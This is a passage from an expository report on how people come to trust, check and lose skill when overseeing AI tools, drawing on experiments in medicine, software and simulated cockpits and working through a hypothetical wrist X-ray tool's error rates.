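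The participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and revised their estimate for another. In the researchers' regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both effects are in the direction the ability model predicts, though the effect of failures is weaker.

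More experience might not correct these beliefs. In a theoretical model, Dreyfuss and Raux show that someone who keeps projecting, and who learns only from the tasks she delegates, never settles on using AI for one kind of task and people for another, even if that would be best. When the AI does better than people on one kind, she concludes that it is more able and must do better on the other kind too.

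In one experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. About half the participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. The others saw a "black box" without human traits. At the end, 34% of those who saw the humanlike AI chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The best choice was the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones, which 55% of the humanlike-AI group and 73% of the black-box group chose.

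Projection probably doesn't account for all of this over-use, because the gap between 78% and 66% is hard to see in so few trials. A participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly would see the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time by luck. But the two groups faced the same success rates, so such luck is a poor explanation for the difference between them. The mistake also made little difference to the number of right answers. Over ten problems of each kind, giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best division.

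The same habit can also make people reject a useful system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on ParentData.org, had misunderstood the question. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones, although parents had rated both sets of answers equally useless. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than advice on baby food.

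The stranger errors lowered people's beliefs about Dewey's performance by 80% more than the humanlike errors did, and their trust by 75% more. Of the group that saw the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use Dewey, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on trust. Dewey was accurate on most questions, and its odd mistakes were weaker evidence against it than the same mistakes would have been against a human adviser.

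A more recent experiment found little sign of projection in what people were willing to pay. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. They averaged 23 cents after errors in the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after errors in the most complex, a difference that could be due to chance.

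The participants may have learned where the tool failed. Someone who had seen it fail only on simple diagrams could bid less on those and just as much on complex ones, and the average over all the new diagrams would hardly change. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see it clearly. Difficulty did affect how useful people said they expected AI to be in a questionnaire, so it may change beliefs without changing bids much.

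The bids also changed little with the error rate. Going from one error in ten to five in ten would cut the expected value of an attempt from 45 cents to 25, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool in this part, so they had some reason not to treat the demonstration as an exact guide.

Projection is sometimes correct. Zhou and colleagues found that language models do fail more often on questions that people find harder. But the models also failed on easy questions, so a supervisor deciding what to check can't assume those are safe.

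None of these experiments on belief tested a model from 2025 or 2026. A newer model would presumably get more of the school mathematics right, so high expectations would be less wrong. People's beliefs may have changed too. In an exploratory analysis by Anthis and colleagues, only the participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy tasks than after five on hard ones.

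### What makes errors learnable

If people can cope with an odd pattern of errors once they see it, it matters how easy the pattern is to see. Bansal and colleagues tested two properties of the error boundary and one of the task. *Parsimony* is how simple the boundary is to describe. A model that fails only on older patients with high blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also fails on younger patients with low blood pressure. *Stochasticity* is how unreliably the boundary separates errors from correct answers. The boundary is more stochastic if the model is sometimes right about older patients with high blood pressure than if it always fails on them.

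*Dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more possible explanations for an error. If each feature can take two values, three features allow 12 rules that combine two features, such as "red and square", and ten features allow 180.

The experiments used a game in which workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing a "compute" button gave the correct answer for no reward. Accepting therefore earned money on average only if the recommendation had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers chose at random which objects were defective, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

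One worker learned only gradually when to override Marvin, which was wrong on every small circle and right on everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. She later learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. The rule had no exceptions, there were three features to consider, and she learned the result of each decision at once.

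Workers scored lower when the boundary combined two rules ("red and square, or small and circle") than when it had one. They also scored lower when objects had more features. For a given number of features, however, they scored higher when a rule had more conditions, because it applied to fewer objects and Marvin's errors were more specific.

Workers' choices improved over time when Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the rule, whether it failed on 70%, 85% or 100% of them. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, workers hardly improved, and only about half made the best choice. The payoffs may partly explain this. For objects that didn't fit the rule, accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents when Marvin was always right, but just 1 cent on average when it was right 85% of the time, so a cautious worker had little to lose by overriding Marvin every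 time.

Each condition had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues removed those with scores in the bottom quarter to filter out people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn, so the results could overstate people's ability. The ranking of the conditions matters more than how quickly the remaining workers learned.

By these measures, it is hard to learn when the wrist tool fails. "Less reliable on children" is a simple rule, and the patient's age is on the request form, but the tool also makes some errors on adults. Because the physician sees far more adults, most of the mistakes she could recall would be on adults, even though the tool works best for them. To find the pattern, she would have to compare error rates, so she would also need to remember how many X-rays of children and of adults the tool read correctly. She would also have to find out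 which answers were wrong, which often happens days later, if at all.

Some error boundaries depend on details that a person can't readily see. A radiologist would have little chance of learning an error rule that depended on the small clues in Zech and colleagues' X-rays to which hospital they came from. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between models accept slightly lower accuracy if the errors become much easier to predict. Their experiments support the general idea but don't establish how much accuracy is worth giving up in a clinic. Researchers have not studied the question much since then, and *Navigating AI Errors*, published in July 2026 by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, still describes comparisons between different patterns of AI error as rare.

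### Cues that stand in for evidence

People often have to decide whether to rely on a system before they have seen many checked answers, and one cue they can use is the accuracy figure the developer supplies. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large experiments with lay people and found that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. The effect of the stated accuracy could also change with the accuracy they observed. The researchers measured trust by asking participants about it and counting how often they changed their own prediction to match the model's.

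A developer's stated performance figure comes from its own test, and a hospital may measure much lower performance, as the Michigan team did with Epic's sepsis model. Clinicians who can compare the figure with their own observations may eventually correct it, but they have much less chance to do so for kinds of patients they rarely see.

People also judge a system by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each participant made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. For the first 20 of the 30 cases, the study used ones that most people in a pilot had felt confident about, though the majority was wrong on some. In different groups, the model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70%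 or 100% of these cases. No one learned whether any prediction was correct. The more often the model had agreed with people on the first 20 cases, the more they relied on it in the last 10.

The effect disappeared in a second experiment, in which participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases before continuing. They then mostly relied on that figure. A third experiment varied how confident participants felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced their reliance on the model if they had mostly agreed with it when they felt sure, but made no difference if they had mostly agreed with it when they felt unsure.

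Agreement is a reasonable guide to accuracy if the person and the system make different mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a tool are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases, and about 94% of the shared answers are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every case, but only 80% of the shared answers are right, so the tool's agreement gives the doctor no new information. A tool that learned from radiologists' reports could share some of their errors. As Lu and Yin point out, people can come to over-rely on a model that shares their biases and under-rely on one that would have corrected them.

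The wording of a language model's answer can also affect how much people believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o (the newest, from 2024) with the models' internal confidence and with whether the answers were right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

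A person's long, fluent explanation is often some evidence of knowledge, because producing one without understanding the subject takes effort. A language model can easily produce one for any question. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this changes how people evaluate information. A search engine returns several documents, and the reader decides which to believe. A language model combines its sources into one answer, which can give the reader "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and rests partly on a disputed claim that language models only continue patterns in text and form no model of the world. The point about readers doesn't depend on that claim, since a fluent answer can discourage checking however the system produced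 it.

Knowing how a system works can also give people confidence. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested the next sentence. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions. Some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions and left more grammatical errors in their letters.

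Rismani and colleagues had expected the opposite. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by the group with the fuller explanation were flawed, compared with 22% in the other group. This reversal is a reason to run a larger study before concluding that such explanations do harm. The researchers also deliberately chose participants with little experience of writing assistants. Still, participants could not have learned which sentences contained mistakes from a general explanation of how text prediction works.

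### What clinicians ask about a tool

Clinicians seem to know that they need more than an accuracy figure. For *"Hello AI"*, Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides why the system had given a particular answer, the pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and what they called its point of view. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions, including the standards those colleagues apply and how well these fit with their own.

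The pathologists' comparison of the system with a colleague resembles human projection, but it led them to ask useful questions. A pathologist who knows that a colleague is strict about borderline tissue can allow for that when she reads his opinion. In Lee and See's terms, the pathologists were asking about the system's purpose and process as well as its performance.

However, the pathologists were talking to researchers who had set aside time to discuss the system. A physician who finds a new box on her screen in the middle of a shift may have no one to ask, and the supplier may not know the answer. If the wrist tool's developers never tested it on children, they can tell her that the data included no children, but not how often the tool will be wrong about them.

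## How experience with a system changes its overseers' beliefs and skills

If the developers can't say how often the wrist tool fails on children, the emergency physician might hope to find out by using it. Using a system changes what people believe about it, and may also change how well they work without it. *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) points out that most research treats the decision-maker as fixed, although her mental model keeps developing as she works. People also filter new evidence through what they already believe, so a wrong belief can survive a lot of contrary experience.

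### How long a rare failure can stay hidden

Suppose the tool errs on 40% of children and 4% of adults, as before, but only 2% of the X-rays are of children. Out of 200 X-rays, the physician can expect 4 of children and 196 of adults, and the tool's expected errors are

children: 4 × 0.40 = 1.6

adults: 196 × 0.04 ≈ 7.8

The probability that any one X-ray is of a child and that the tool misreads it is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. The chance that 200 X-rays include no such error is therefore

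(1 − 0.008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

One physician in five would finish her first 200 X-rays without the tool making a mistake on a child. The others would learn of a mistake only if someone discovered it. If only one error in four comes to light, the probability of a revealed error on a child falls to 0.002 per X-ray, and the chance of seeing none in 200 X-rays rises to (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰, or about 67%. A physician would need about 370 X-rays to have a 95% chance of learning of at least one such error if every error came to light, and about 1,500 if one in four did.

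One error may not be enough to reveal the pattern. Suppose the tool errs on 4% of adults, and the physician thinks its error rate on children is equally likely to be 4% or 40%. She then sees four children and finds out whether the tool was right about each.

| Errors on four children | Chance of this if the tool errs on 40% | Chance of this if it errs on 4% | Her probability afterwards that it errs on 40% |
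|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 85% | 13% |
| 1 | 35% | 14% | 71% |
| 2 | 35% | 1% | 98% |

Even with perfect records and perfect reasoning, the physician has a 13% chance of seeing no errors and becoming fairly confident of something false. She has a 35% chance of seeing one error and being left suspicious but unsure. A department could learn faster than one physician. If ten physicians pooled 200 X-rays each, the chance of no revealed error on a child would be only about 2%, even if three in four errors stayed hidden. But someone would have to record the patient's age with each error.

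### Late and selective feedback

The errors that come to light in a hospital are a biased sample of the total. If the tool misses a child's fracture and the physician sends the child home, continuing pain may bring the child back. If the tool mistakes a growth plate for a fracture and she puts on a cast, the arm will be healthy when the cast comes off, and everyone may assume a fracture has healed. She is therefore much more likely to hear about the missed fracture than about the needless cast. But she may never learn of the missed fracture either, because the child may return a week later, when she has read dozens more X-rays, and see another doctor.

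*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. Those who check learn whether the AI was right, while those who accept the answer get a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism. When users learned from one another's experience, their beliefs became more alike, but average over-reliance stayed at about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to about 0.51 when seeing others accept answers unchecked made users more inclined to do the same. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not observations of real people, but they suggest that colleagues' confidence in a tool is weak evidence that it is reliable if none of them has checked its answers.

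Even immediate feedback on every case may not correct a false belief. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as not. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

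The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians rated the reliability of the AI's labels at 3.65 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant neutral and 4 meant somewhat reliable.

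Physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive," which made the labels look informative. A physician who gave the drug at the average rates would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the other 30. Among treated patients, about 70% recovered in each group, so she had to compare only those patients to discover that the labels meant nothing.

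In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, although the correct answer was 0 for both groups. Because the recovery rate was high, most patients who took the drug got better, which is easy to mistake for an effect of the drug.

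Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. These reasons explain their early treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The study is better evidence about labels than about AI in particular, because no group received the same labels from a human source, and physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not treat patients differently. In an earlier study, the same researchers found a similar pattern among lay people. The task was artificial, but learning was easier than it would be with the wrist tool, because the labels were wrong throughout and every outcome appeared immediately.

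### When one failure counts for too much

Experience can also make people trust a system too little. Biswas describes *algorithm aversion*, a sharp loss of trust after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, as one of the field's robust findings. The parents who lost trust in the Dewey chatbot after seeing its stranger mistakes are an example.

A large loss of trust can be justified if it is confined to the right cases. Suppose the physician again starts out thinking the tool is equally likely to misread 4% or 40% of children's X-rays, and it misreads the first one she checks. That error is ten times as likely at the 40% rate, so her probability for that rate should rise from 50% to 91%. But one error on a child's X-ray is weak evidence about adults, on whom she has seen the tool succeed hundreds of times. If she stopped using it for adults too, her distrust would lack what Lee and See call specificity,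 and her accuracy on adults would fall from 96% to her own 80%.

The failures that people notice may also be a poor sample of a system's failures. Errors that look absurd are easy to spot and remember, while plausible ones may go unnoticed. A tool that makes a few obvious errors could therefore lose more trust than a less accurate tool that makes subtle ones.

People may also reject good advice without having seen a failure. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as a possible reason, especially among experienced examiners, but don't link the rejections to an earlier error by the AI. The examiners may have preferred their own judgement.

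### When the system changes

An update can invalidate what an overseer has correctly learned about which cases a system gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Her rule for using the system is now wrong, and she has no way of knowing that.

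Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* with a user's mental model if the new version is right wherever she correctly trusted the old one. Developers don't usually know what each user believes, so the researchers also define a compatibility score that doesn't depend on the user:

C = (number of cases both versions get right) / (number of cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the update has introduced no new errors. The old wrist tool was right on 942 of 1,000 X-rays. Suppose the developers add children's X-rays to the training data, and the new version is right on 48 of the 50 children and 915 of the 950 adults, or 963 X-rays in all. It corrects 41 of the old version's errors but misreads 20 X-rays that the old version got right, so C is 922/942, or about 0.98.

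Even with that reassuring score, all 20 new errors might be on adults who have metal plates from earlier surgery. After the update, a physician who knew the old boundary would trust the tool too much on those adults and too little on children. She would keep reading the children's X-rays herself and get 40 right, when the tool would now get 48.

To test how updates affect people, the researchers used the assembly-line game with the AI called Marvin. After 75 of the 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. One group got a compatible update, which only removed errors, for example by narrowing them from all blue squares to small blue squares. Another got an incompatible update, which also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. Workers did better after the compatible update than with no update. After the incompatible one, they did worse than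 workers whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn a new boundary between the objects Marvin judged correctly and those it got wrong. Workers saw the result of every decision immediately, so a clinician who has to wait for results would probably take longer to adjust.

Ordinary training does little to stop an updated model from making errors on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always raised the AUC, but the compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also got right, was only between 0.40 and 0.76. In the worst case, a model of hospital deaths, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while the new version got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong. A jump from 200 examples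 to 5,000 is extreme, so these figures probably overstate the disruption from a typical commercial update.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding a second penalty to the usual training loss L:

L_c = L + λ_c × D

Here D counts the loss only on cases that the old version got right, and λ_c sets how much weight those cases receive. In the researchers' simulations, a moderate weight made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, while a very high weight reduced accuracy more.

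Language models improve quickly, so a belief that a user formed about an earlier model is often too pessimistic. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), though a later correction lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably.

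Someone who watched GPT-4 fail at an hour-long programming job in 2023 and never tried a newer model would probably underestimate current models on such jobs. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months, which would still mean eightfold growth in a year. This growth is a good reason to discard an old belief that a model can't do some long task, but a poor reason to trust the model with it, because a model fails half the tasks at its horizon and the horizon doesn't help predict which ones.

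### What happens to skill when the AI does the looking

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skill when automation takes over their routine work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of their work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Software that marks suspected growths on the video can increase this rate. In one randomised trial cited by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion*, such software raised it from 40.4% to 54.8%.

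Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. Across 1,443 examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Other changes over those months, such as in the patients or the workload, could therefore explain some or all of the drop. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", a label for results from a single study or from designs with this kind of weakness.

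Even if the AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over years. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software searching with them. The Science Media Centre, which collects experts' comments on new research for journalists, quoted one expert who was concerned that people overseeing an AI might put less effort into their own decisions.

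In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any effect lasts after the software is removed. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

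| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

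The two studies also differ in timing, because Budzyń and colleagues looked at unassisted examinations while the endoscopists were using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues looked at examinations after AI use had ended. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using the software. A hospital that keeps the software would not benefit from such a recovery, because its endoscopists would still be in the habit of using AI when they met a case that the AI couldn't handle.

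Inflammatory bowel disease may provide such cases. Pedersen and colleagues note that abnormal tissue can look different in these patients, and that the software may not have been trained to recognise the difference. The disease was the reason for 13% of the colonoscopies in their trial.

Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging but no more conclusive. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection did not decline, a result that a letter titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the endoscopists may have improved with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but their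 study covered only six endoscopists.

### Learning a skill with AI help

Someone who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial sponsored by the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn Trio, a programming library that was new to all of them. Every engineer completed two coding tasks, and half of the engineers had an AI assistant for these. They all then took a quiz that covered the library's concepts, code reading and debugging.

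The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter less, though news reports often describe it as "17% lower". *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an effect of 0.74 standard deviations, with a 1% probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

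The engineers' scores may have depended on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The researchers didn't assign these styles of use, so the engineers who handed over the coding may have been less skilled or less interested to begin with. The overall gap may also have arisen because the group without AI ran into more errors. The Decoder reports that working through these errors apparently helped that group understand the library.

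Because access to the assistant was randomized, the trial is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish colonoscopy study. But it measured what people learned in a short session with an unfamiliar tool, so it can't show whether experienced engineers lose skill over years of using AI.

In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge of AI-assisted development, and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code. These figures reflect opinions, not measurements of skill. In the paper's interviews, 19 of 20 developers said they built up their own understanding before giving AI unfamiliar work. The other had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology, and could check how the program behaved but not whether the underlying code was sound.

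### What an independent answer is worth

That developer could still catch an error that showed up when the program ran, but would have had trouble finding one that only a reader of the code would notice. Most of the wrist tool's errors are of the second kind, because the physician usually has to decide on treatment before anything else reveals a mistake. Her main check is to read the X-ray herself and see whether she agrees with the tool.

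The value of this check depends on her skill. Suppose that for 60% of children the tool is right about whether there is a fracture, and that her mistakes are independent of the tool's. When the tool is wrong and her own reading is right, she will disagree with it.

| Her own accuracy on children | Share of the tool's errors with which she disagrees | Chance that she is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
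| 80% | 80% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 61% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |

If she were 80% accurate, she would disagree with most of the tool's errors and would do well to follow her own reading when they disagreed. At 60%, she could no longer tell from a disagreement which of them was more likely to be right, although it could still prompt her to call a colleague. Comparing her reading with the tool's is less useful on adults, because the tool is right about 96% of them. Even if she were 80% accurate on adults, she would be right in only 14% of those disagreements.

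An overseer who can't read a child's X-ray, or who looks at the tool's box first and accepts it, has no independent answer to compare with the tool's. A specialist or a second scan could still catch the error, but she would need a reason to ask for either.

Losing this check would also make it harder for her to correct a false belief about the tool, because some errors are discovered only when an overseer disagrees and investigates. If people discovered one in ten errors instead of one in four, the chance that they would find no errors on children among 200 X-rays would rise from 67% to 85%.

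## Why people check a reliable system less

The physician can catch the wrist tool's errors only if she takes the time to read the X-ray herself, and she has had little reason to. For eight months, nearly every check has confirmed the tool's result and taken time that another patient needed. Her attention is limited, and she has learned that checking the tool is a poor use of it, so she isn't necessarily lazy or careless if she now glances at the X-ray and moves on.

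### When a check is worth its cost

Someone who weighed up each check would make it when

believed error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

The left side is the expected benefit of checking. The loss is the harm done if a wrong answer goes through, and the cost includes the delay to other work.

Suppose a tool more accurate than the wrist tool is wrong on 2% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones. On a common scale, an uncaught error does 100 units of harm, and a check takes 2 units of effort and has a 0.8 chance of catching an error. If the physician believes the error rate is 2%, she expects a check to prevent 0.02 × 100 × 0.8 = 1.6 units of harm, which is less than the effort, so she skips it. If the case is in fact unfamiliar, the check would have prevented an expected 0.20 × 100 × 0.8 = 16 units, eight times the effort. She is equally careful in both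 cases, but her estimate is right only for the familiar one. Skipping the check there saves her time, while skipping it on an unfamiliar case exposes the patient to a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer.

As with the wrist tool, knowing the exact average error rate would not help. If 20 cases in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the tool's overall error rate is 2.36%. A check is then worth about 1.9, still slightly too little to justify doing it, so a physician who went by the average would check nothing. The table compares her with two other physicians.

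| What she checks | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Cost of checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 cases | 18.9 | 1,888 | 2,000 | −112 |
| Only the 20 unfamiliar cases | 3.2 | 320 | 40 | 280 |

Telling her to check everything would be slightly worse than letting her check nothing. Checking just the unfamiliar cases is by far the best policy, but she can follow it only if she can tell which cases are unfamiliar.

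The other terms in the rule matter too. With these figures, a check is worthwhile once the believed error rate passes 2.5%. If the waiting room fills up and the burden of a check rises from 2 to 10, the threshold becomes 12.5%. If the burden stays at 2 but an overseer's skill has faded so far that she would catch only one error in ten, the benefit of checking an unfamiliar case is also 2, no more than the burden. The person who does the check is also seldom the one who suffers most from the error. If the physician feels only a tenth of the patient's loss, her benefit from checking even the unfamiliar case is 1.6, less than the burden of 2.

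Physicians don't do this calculation when they read X-rays. The rule leaves out what a check teaches the physician about the tool, so early checks are worth more than the formula implies. It also treats attention as fully under people's control, when it can drift even from a task they fully intend to watch.

### An experiment with four gauges

The classic evidence that people neglect automated tasks comes from experiments in a simulated cockpit. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of these two.

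Each person had three jobs to manage at once on a computer screen. They did two by hand, keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks. An automatic system handled the third, watching four gauges for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. If the system detected this, a red light came on and the fault was gone within four seconds. If the system missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

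The system's reliability was constant for one group. For half of that group, it caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught 9 of the 16 (56%). For the second group, reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Each participant completed twelve blocks over four sessions.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. On average, people whose system varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those whose system had constant reliability caught 33%. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the system off without warning. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still missed more faults than the other group.

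The checking rule explains only part of this. It predicts that people will watch more closely when the system misses seven faults in a block than when it misses two, yet the researchers found no significant difference in detection rate between the two halves of the constant group. The variable system's average reliability was about 72%, between those of the two constant systems, so the rule would also put that group's detection rate in between. Detection seemed to depend on whether the system's performance changed.

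Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, a fixed view that people form when they first use a device and that similar experiences then reinforce. Under the rule, people with a steady system stop revising their believed error rate, while those with a changeable one never settle on a figure. But the experiment had only 24 people across four versions of the task, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the reliability level. A system that misses 44% of faults is also hardly reliable, so the experiment is better evidence about steadiness than about high accuracy.

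The wrist tool is steady in just this way, because the rare child hardly disturbs its record.

In the other experiment, people had no joystick or fuel to manage and only had to watch the gauges. They detected the system's failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability. The first group could evidently see the pointers well enough, so they missed failures because of their other tasks. They were also partly following the researchers' instructions to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though the researchers had also told them that the automatic system was not completely reliable and needed supervision.

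### Workload, expertise and the degree of automation

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, joined this research to the separate work on automation bias. In their account, a person's attitude to automation, the system's reliability and consistency, and competing tasks all influence how much attention she gives to the information behind the system's output. If she gives it less attention, she understands the situation less well. Nothing happens as long as the system is right, and each uneventful case strengthens her tendency to look less closely. When the system is wrong, she makes an omission or commission error. If she notices the failure, the tendency weakens.

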